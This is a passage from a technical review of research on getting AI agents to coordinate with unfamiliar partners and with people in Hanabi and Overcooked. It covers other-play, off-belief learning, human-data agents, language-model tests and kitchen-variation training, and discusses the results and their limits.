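Real Hanabi has many more conventions, and their meaning changes with the situation, so a handful of recordings won't reveal them all. But its hints also have a literal meaning that everyone understands. The two best-known Hanabi methods that use no human data train agents to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions, rather than trying to guess the ones people use.

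### Other-play: removing arbitrary choices

Self-play agents do invent codes like Ann's. In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 24.0 points with copies of themselves but only 2.5 with each other. One agent used a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same colour to mean "play the second card".

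The researchers' alternative, other-play, uses the fact that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck changes nothing about the game. During training, the program shuffles the colour names separately for each player at the start of every game. The policy π then maximises

E[V(π, φ(π))], with φ drawn at random from Φ.

Here Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π) is the agent's own policy after one of them. Hanabi has 120 colour relabellings, the same as the number of codes in the example. If an agent says "red" to mean the first card, its partner may hear "blue" or "green", so the code works no better than chance and the agent has no reason to learn it. Numbers aren't interchangeable, because players have to play the 1s before the 2s. Agents trained this way therefore usually base their conventions on numbers.

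Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3. The average reached 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

To test the method with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Both agents played the same shuffled decks, so luck with the cards affected them equally, and no person played the same deck twice.

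| | Other-play | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (± standard error) | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
| Games that ended with all lives lost | 45% | 85% |

Other-play scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3 (p = .004). Pairs kept their points when they ran out of lives, so the averages are higher than they would be under the usual rule. A hand-written agent designed to play well with people had averaged about 15 in an earlier study, so other-play did roughly as well without anyone programming human habits into it. But the two studies had different players and conditions, and the 2020 test included no agent trained on human games.

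The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 with agents from other runs of the same method and network, but it scored only 9 with people. Agents trained with the same method can evidently share habits that people don't have.

Other-play has two main limitations. Designers have to tell it which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and it removes only the conventions that these relabellings disrupt. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not affect that rule, but a stranger could not guess it.

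### Off-belief learning: starting from the literal meaning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took a more direct approach. Their agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen the actions, while expecting all future actions to come from the policy it is learning, π₁. For each possible action a after a history h, it estimates

Q(h, a) = E[score from taking a in situation s and following π₁ afterwards], with s drawn from P(s | h, π₀).

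The situation s includes the cards the agent can't see. At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random player who says "green" has no hidden purpose, so the hint tells the agent only which cards are green. The agent still expects its partner to make good use of the hints it receives, so the agent has a reason to give informative ones.

The paper illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a lamp without penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob gains 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess.

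Self-play agents use the lamp as a code. They score 10 with their own copies, but with agents from other runs they score 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes match. In off-belief learning, Bob assumes the lamp was set at random. Guessing is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 on average, so he takes 0.5 instead. Knowing this, Alice expects 0.5 if she uses the lamp, 1 if she ends the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 if she removes the barrier. She removes it, and every pair scores 5.

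Training a best response to a random partner would not find this solution, because Alice would expect Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal, so paying to show it to him would be pointless. Off-belief learning avoids this by treating only past actions as random.

The method can then build conventions in stages. A second-level agent interprets past actions as if a first-level agent had taken them. Since first-level agents share useful facts, it can infer that a card its partner pointed out is probably worth playing. Agents at each further level interpret actions as if they came from the level below. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has only one solution for a given starting policy, so in theory separate training runs should end up with the same conventions.

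They tested the agents with one another and with a clone of people who had played on an online board game site.

| Agent | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

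The self-play agents used a different network, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Level 1 shows that two agents can score almost 21 points without conventions. Its much lower score with the clone suggests that literal hints aren't enough when the partner interprets hints by convention.

The higher levels also behave more like people. When Fukushima and colleagues applied their measure to five levels of off-belief learning, the gap between predicted and actual failures rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, not far below the 26.2 for people. So agents can work out some extra meanings, such as that a hinted card is usually playable. The measure can't show whether they find the same meanings as people, because two agents with a private code would also have a large gap.

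Off-belief learning doesn't use a varied partner population, so its success doesn't support Strouse and colleagues' view that diverse partners are the key. Its guarantee of a single solution also doesn't carry over directly to Overcooked, where both players move at once. The designers would first have to treat simultaneous moves as sequential, and the order they chose could change the result.

### Tests with people and agents trained on human games

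*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports a much larger test with people, using agents trained on about 235,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. The researchers compared an ordinary cloned-partner agent with a new one, which they trained in two steps and improved with a third during play:

1. They used search to find better moves for the clone, with a penalty for departing from human play. Varying the penalty gave them partners with different levels of skill.
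2. They trained the agent as a best response to these partners, with a weaker penalty to discourage moves that exploited flaws in the human model.
3. During real games, the agent searched ahead from its learned policy to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Fifty-six people, from newcomers to experts, each played one game with the cloned-partner agent, one with the new agent and one with a human expert. The players used random names and couldn't chat, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were AI.

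| Players | With a human expert | With the cloned-partner agent | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The researchers conclude that their agent was a better partner for strangers than human experts were. Its overall lead was 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the two averages are treated as independent, so the lead could be due to chance. Comparing each person's own games might give a more precise estimate.

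Two experts who had never met averaged 23 points, probably because they knew the same conventions, while an expert and a beginner averaged 9. Knowing one community's conventions very well evidently helps little with people outside it. The agents had learned from a broader group that included few experts, which may be why they did better with beginners and intermediate players than with experts.

In a second test, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The new agent averaged 22.2 points and the cloned-partner agent 21.2 (p = .097). The new agent had a perfect score in 32% of its games, compared with 23% for the cloned-partner agent (p = .058). Both results suggest that the new agent is better, but they don't establish it. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and could get used to it, which may partly explain why both averages were higher than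 in the first test.

Neither test included an agent trained without human data. The researchers thought the comparison would be unfair, because earlier agents of that type had scored about 16 points with a similar clone, while their own two scored about 23. But their agents had trained with human models like that clone, so those scores don't show how an agent trained without human data would have done with the same people.

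### The 2025 challenge

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* gave both kinds of agent the same test. To make the test partners, the organisers first cloned the players in their full collection, which includes more than 100,000 two-player games. They then improved the clones with human-regularised self-play to produce four human proxies, two for each team size.

The clones needed improving because they often lost all their lives. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. After the extra training, none of the proxies scored zero in more than 0.4% of games. They became slightly worse at predicting human moves, but the two-player proxies still predicted 63% of them correctly.

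The penalty for departing from human play was essential. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies, so it had apparently learned the conventions but could not play reliably. When the organisers trained the same clone further without the penalty, its average with two proxies fell to 6.9.

Entrants can train their agents on a small public dataset. The organisers set some of its games aside for checking, which leaves 1,000 for each team size. These are the average scores on the first leaderboard for several methods the organisers tested. A dash means that they didn't test the method with that team size.

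| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | – |
| Cloned-partner | Public | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| FCP | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Human-regularised self-play | Public | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone alone | Public | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Cloned-partner | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |

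Off-belief learning used none of the public data, yet it scored 1.6 points higher than the next best two-player agent limited to that data. Cloned-partner training beat off-belief learning by a similar margin when it had about a hundred times as much data.

The difference between the clones makes this plausible. The clone trained on public data predicted 46% of people's moves in the test games, and the one trained on the full collection predicted 67%. A thousand games is far more than the 76 that Carroll and colleagues recorded for Overcooked, but it was too few to learn Hanabi's conventions well. The organisers didn't test any amount in between, so it's unclear how many games cloned-partner training needs to catch up.

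The result with the full collection probably overstates the benefit of human data, because that agent trained with a clone built from the same games the organisers used to build the proxies. The off-belief learning agent did not train with such a clone, so its win over the agent trained on public data is more convincing.

FCP did better than self-play, but it scored 7 points less than off-belief learning. Its population had 144 partners, four versions from each of 36 training runs. In Overcooked, a range of skill had been enough to prepare an agent for people, but in Hanabi a less skilled version of a self-play agent is still likely to use that agent's private code, so adding it doesn't bring the population closer to human conventions. The organisers trained only one FCP agent and didn't include a population designed to have different conventions, so this result is weak evidence against partner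 diversity in general.

The three-player results don't test the crossover again, because the organisers had no trained off-belief agent for that game. Of the agents trained for Hanabi on little or no human data, human-regularised self-play did best, with 14.0 points. It had done much worse than cloned-partner training in the two-player game, so neither way of using the small dataset was consistently better. In Hu and colleagues' three-player test, off-belief learning had scored at most 14.1 with a different clone.

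None of these agents combined off-belief learning with the public games. A designer could start from conventions that agents can work out and use the games only to learn the arbitrary ones. This might need much less data than learning everything from people.

### Whom the proxies represent

The proxies are models of one online community whose members share a published set of conventions. The organisers checked, among other things, how much information the proxies had about a card before playing it and how often they gave hints, but all the checks used games or clones from that community. The organisers acknowledge that the proxies still need to play with real people.

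The recorded games also went unusually well. The two-player games in the full collection average 23.1 points, compared with 15.9 for the Board Game Arena games, and none scored zero. Like the filtered Overcooked recordings, the collection contains few examples of partnerships that fail, so a proxy built from it is a poor substitute for a beginner.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) applied the measure of extra meaning to the challenge's public two-player games. It found a gap of 27.6 percentage points, larger than for any level of off-belief learning. Off-belief learning's score of 21 points with the proxies is more impressive given that the proxies came from a group that relies heavily on conventions. Beginners, who know few conventions, might find off-belief learning easier to play with, but these studies did not test that.

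### Language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they might have learned human conventions without training on recorded games. The challenge organisers tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, in 100 games per condition. With two players, it averaged 5.4 points when its instructions described only the current state of the game, and 9.9 when they also explained the community's conventions. With three players, it averaged 14.4 without the conventions and 14.6 with them, slightly more than any agent trained on the public data.

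Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, mostly copies of the same model. The best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in the two-player game, far more than it did with the proxies, but its teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

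The researchers also added one copy of the stronger Grok 3 Mini to teams of o4-mini, which raised the average score by about 1.7 points. This is encouraging, because separately trained self-play agents often fail completely when they play together, but the result covers only one pair of models.

More recent models still invent arbitrary codes. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models the cat-and-dog game and told them their partner might be a different model. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro switched on the lamp to mean "cat", but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog" and called that the natural convention. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually chose the safe option of removing the barrier.

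Greater ability didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when they reasoned for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Telling the models they were playing with an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier in about 75% of cases to about 5%. It apparently expected its copy to understand the lamp, but the models had no consistent code.

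Hayler and colleagues found that the models coordinated better when they all received the same short text of general principles for playing with strangers. With the text, they consistently removed the barrier in the cat-and-dog game. Developers could agree on such a text for their own agents, but people won't have read it, so an agent that plays with people would still need to find out which conventions they use.

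## 2025 and 2026: varying the kitchen instead of the partner

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered whether agents fail with people only because people lead them into unfamiliar situations. If that is the main problem, agents may just need practice in a wider range of situations, without a model of people or a varied set of partners. Researchers returned to this idea in 2025, first by changing where training games start and then by changing the kitchen.

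### Failing when there is nothing to agree on

*OvercookedV2* starts with a variant of the cat-and-dog game from off-belief learning. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. He doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers, because an even number always means a cat.

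The researchers trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned only what the bulbs for those buttons meant. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random had seen every bulb, and he guessed correctly with every partner.

The random Alice helped Bob only by showing him more situations, since she was not a model of anyone and followed no convention that Bob could learn. Separately trained agents can therefore score low together because their conventions clash, or just because one of them has never seen the situation before.

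### Starting games from more situations

To find out which problem affects Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents in each kitchen as follows:

1. Pair every agent with every other agent, let them play, and save every tenth state of the game.
2. Train each agent by self-play, starting each game from a saved state picked at random.
3. Repeat with the improved agents, for ten rounds in total.

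Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, for the same number of steps as an ordinary self-play agent. The table shows average scores with copies and with agents from other training runs.

| Kitchen | Ordinary, with copies | Ordinary, with other runs | Saved states, with copies | Saved states, with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
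| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The researchers conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination in the narrow sense. This fits the results in Forced Coordination, where the saved states removed 87% of the gap between the two kinds of partner. They removed 58% of it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, a loop with two equally good directions, they removed only 40%, so clashing conventions may still matter there.

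Some of the improvement may not come from wider experience. All ten agents started from the same collection of states. If most of those states showed cooks walking clockwise, they could have led every agent to do the same, much as a few observations steered self-play in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments. The saved states also came from games between the same ten agents that later played together in the test, whereas a designer preparing an agent for strangers wouldn't have recordings of those strangers.

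The study did not measure scores with people, and agents from separate runs are an imperfect substitute. In Cramped Room, ordinary self-play agents did almost as well with each other as with their own copies, so this test showed little problem. But when the researchers tried the 2019 agents in that kitchen, plates left on the counters disrupted them, as Knott and colleagues had also found. The agents stood in corners or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. They could do every step of the recipe, so this supports the explanation based on unfamiliar situations and shows that people create situations that other agents don't.

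### Kitchens where one cook knows the recipe

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) makes a related criticism of the original kitchens. All five have a single fixed recipe, so an agent knows what its partner is cooking and is unsure only about where its partner will go.

The new version of the game in *OvercookedV2* adds several ingredients and limits how far agents can see. The recipe changes during the game, and only one of the two agents can see it. Delivering the wrong soup costs 20 points, so an agent that ignores its partner and alternates between two possible recipes scores zero on average. There are three kinds of task, each in a simple and a harder kitchen:

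- In grounded coordination, the agent that knows the recipe can pay to press a button that shows it to the other.
- In test-time protocol formation, there is no button, but both agents learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to work out a code by trial and error during the game.
- In demo cook, the agent that knows the recipe can start cooking, and the other has to infer the recipe from the ingredients it uses.

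Self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 when paired with copies of themselves. They used private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. These are the average scores between agents from separate runs of each method.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Saved states | Other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
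| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

No method did well overall. FCP scored highest in four of the six kitchens, but never above 46, and its population came from only eight training runs. The researchers expected off-belief learning to do well where agents can take a penalty to use the button, but did not test it.

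The simple demo-cook kitchen is an exception. Starting from saved states tripled the score there and removed about 60% of the gap, a larger share than in Coordination Ring, so much of the difficulty evidently still comes from unfamiliar situations. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests whether agents cooperate better when they can tell what their partner is attending to. It uses only this one of the new kitchens, and a good result here would be weaker evidence of coordination than one in the test-time kitchens.

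### Self-play in many kitchens

Knott and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that truly robust agents would need to train in different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, took this much further. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play except that the kitchen changes from game to game. If V(π, μ, m) is the expected score of policies π and μ in kitchen m, the agent learns to maximise

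E[V(π, π, m)], with m drawn from a large set of kitchens.

Both players follow π, so the agent never trains with a different partner. The researchers hoped that it would learn general rules, such as putting onions in whichever pot needs them, because a memorised route would be useless in the next kitchen.

The researchers first tried the idea in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides and score only while they stand on different green squares. Agents trained with the squares in one place tend to settle on a routine, such as red going up and blue going down. CEC agents trained with randomly placed squares and starting positions. When paired with agents from other training runs, they scored 0.931 in the fixed version, which they had never seen. A partner that always responded perfectly would score 0.955.

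For Overcooked, the program generates each kitchen in four steps:

1. Take the walls of one of the five original kitchens and remove everything else.
2. Put at least one onion dispenser, dish dispenser, pot and serving point where a player can reach them, then add extra ones at random.
3. Place the players at random, in separate rooms if the walls divide the kitchen.
4. Rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees half the time.

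The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It rejects any whose dispensers, pots and serving points match those of an original kitchen, so the agent never trains on the five originals. However, each original has the same walls as about a fifth of the training kitchens. The results therefore show that an agent can cope with rearranged equipment, but they don't show whether it can cope with a new floor plan.

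Every agent trained for 3 billion steps. In the original kitchens, CEC agents from separate runs did better together than agents that had trained in those kitchens by self-play, FCP or a method called E3T. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents scored nothing.

The agents' movements suggest why. In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always walked clockwise and another always anticlockwise, and they played badly together. A CEC agent used more of the kitchen, spent most of its time near the pots, dispensers and serving point, and could work with either.

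### The 2025 study with people

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with the agents in random order and rated each one on seven questions.

Training in varied kitchens prepared CEC to work with people better than training with varied partners prepared FCP. CEC scored significantly higher with people (p < .001), although it had no model of people, had trained only with itself and, unlike FCP, had not trained in the test kitchen. This is some of the best evidence from real people for the explanation Carroll and colleagues had doubted.

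E3T scored higher still. It is also a form of self-play, but training replaces some of the partner's actions with random ones, and another network learns to predict what the partner will do. The 2019 study lacked an agent trained with a partner that was erratic but not modelled on people, and E3T is close to that. The 2025 study had no agent trained with a cloned partner, so we can't tell from it whether modelling the partner on people adds anything beyond making it erratic.

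The researchers also gave copies of the CEC agent another 100 million steps of self-play in each test kitchen. This improved their scores with other agents, but they still did worse than E3T with people, so practice in the test kitchens alone does not explain E3T's lead.

People nevertheless preferred the CEC agents, rating them the most adaptable, most enjoyable and least frustrating. The CEC agents also collided with people least often. The version with extra practice had significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may score lower because it gives way to people even when their plan is inefficient. They also note that CEC was still improving when training stopped, so its scores might rise with more practice.

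### Conventions that work in every kitchen

Changing the kitchen breaks a convention only if the convention depends on the layout. Jha and colleagues made their grid game harder by adding two pink squares, so that agents could score on either pair. Paired with agents from other training runs, CEC scored 0.404 in the fixed version and 0.446 in new ones. It still beat FCP, which scored 0.251 in the fixed version, but its score was less than half what it had been before the pink squares were added. The researchers understate this drop by calling it a slight reduction.

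Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2026 with a foraging task based on neuroscience experiments. The task has two goals, and two agents score only when both reach the same goal and stay there. CEC agents trained with the goals in many positions did well when the goals were in new positions, but they scored lower with an unfamiliar partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

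A rule such as "meet at the goal further left" would work almost wherever the goals were placed, so moving them gives agents no reason to abandon it. An agent from another run might have learned to go right instead. In the first grid game, by contrast, the agents needed different squares, and moving the squares would often leave each agent closer to a different one. Each agent could then go to the nearer square without any convention.

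Conventions also survived in Overcooked. When Zhang and colleagues put several CEC agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

### Changing the task without changing the kitchen

Varying the kitchen requires a simulator that lets designers rearrange it. State blocking removes this requirement by using penalties that affect partners much as obstacles would. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* calls the results virtual environments, although the agent being trained still plays the original game.

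The researchers tested this in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. They can divide the four goals in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with agents from other training runs. FCP raised the second score to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957. The researchers left out CEC because it requires modifying the environment. But Jha and colleagues had done that in a similar game by moving the goals, so testing CEC here seems feasible.

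### First attempts to vary partners as well

Varying the kitchens may leave some conventions in place, which is a reason to vary the partners too. Jha and colleagues did this by combining CEC with E3T's random partner actions. In the original kitchens, the score between separate runs fell from 130.5 to 28.2. During training, the combined method earned about half as much reward as CEC alone. The researchers think the combination made the learning problem too noisy for their network size and amount of training.

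*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) had more success. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens and trained an agent in them alongside earlier versions of itself. For each earlier version, the program kept a list of the kitchens where the pair had scored worst and gave the agent extra practice with those combinations. In five new kitchens, the agent did better with a human proxy than agents from three other methods that vary the training kitchens. They also report better results with real people.

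Choosing combinations by their low scores worked better than choosing them by regret, the reverse of what Chaudhary and colleagues had found. The available partners may explain the difference. Chaudhary and colleagues' adversary could search for a partner that did nothing, while You and colleagues chose from earlier versions of a single agent, most of which could probably cook. Partners from a single training run probably also share conventions, so the agent trained with them would have practised with partners that differed more in skill than in how they cooked.

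### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Zhang and colleagues' study was the first of these studies to use partners from several independent runs. The 2025 curriculum study casts doubt on their claim that nobody had successfully combined the two kinds of variety before them. In their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), they first train six partners separately by CEC and keep an early, a middle and a late version of each, which gives 18 partners. They then freeze the partners and train a new agent with them, changing both the partner and the kitchen between games.

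The less skilled versions follow FCP, where they had greatly improved the agent. The main addition is a second task for the agent, which is to predict the next state of the game. Training maximises

E[V(π, μ, m)] − λL, where L = E[−log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)].

The first part is the expected score over partners μ and kitchens m. In the second, zₜ is the agent's internal summary of the game so far, aₜ is the action it is about to take, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The loss L is small when the agent gave the true next state a high probability. It is 0.22 for a probability of 80% and 1.61 for 20%. The weight λ sets how much prediction counts.

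The agent chooses its own action and the rules of the game are fixed, so the partner's action is usually the hardest part of the next state to predict. Learning to predict the next state should therefore make the agent focus on its partner. The trained agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had never trained on human play. When the researchers removed the prediction task, agents from separate training runs played clearly worse together.

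The agent also used what it learned about its partner. In one Coordination Ring scene, the agent is holding an onion. The closer pot contains one onion and the farther pot contains two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to put the onion in the closer pot and leave the other pot to its partner. With a beginner, it more often walks to the fuller pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

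CECP outscored FCP, MEP and CoMeDi even though its partners were no more varied than theirs. On the researchers' scale of behavioural differences, CECP's partners averaged 0.30 in the original kitchens, compared with 0.31 for FCP's, 0.34 for MEP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. CECP's advantage therefore probably came more from the varied kitchens and the prediction task than from greater differences between partners.

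### The 2026 study with people

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people and assigned each to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, neither of which CECP had seen in training. Each person played one game with CECP and one with each of five other agents, in random order. The five were CEC, FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, which was rewarded for working out which partner it had. All five except CEC had trained in the test kitchen.

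CECP scored significantly higher than every other agent. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Each person played only one game with each agent, and the analysis seems to have counted each game once, so the p-values don't have the problem found in the 2024 and 2025 studies of generated partners.

The study doesn't show how much of the lead over CEC came from the varied partners. CECP also had the prediction task, and people didn't play with a version that had only one of the two additions. They also didn't play with E3T, which had outscored CEC with people the year before.

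None of the six agents had trained on human play, so the result is clear progress among human-free methods but doesn't test whether human data would have helped. The researchers could fairly easily have included an agent trained with a cloned partner, because they had fitted a second clone in each kitchen to the games they didn't use for the human proxy.

That agent would have had the advantage of practising in the test kitchen, as FCP did. A fairer agent to compare with CECP would learn from recordings in some kitchens and then play with people in others. Yang and colleagues' human models might make this possible, since they start from an agent trained by self-play across many kitchens, the kind of agent CEC produces.

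The choice of kitchens matters too. Both studies with people used onion-only kitchens, where people can differ in how they move and share the work but not in what they cook. In 2024, Liang and colleagues found that cloned-partner training did much better against artificial populations when players could choose between two soups. No one has yet tested CECP with people in such a kitchen, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying it on more complex tasks such as those in *OvercookedV2*.
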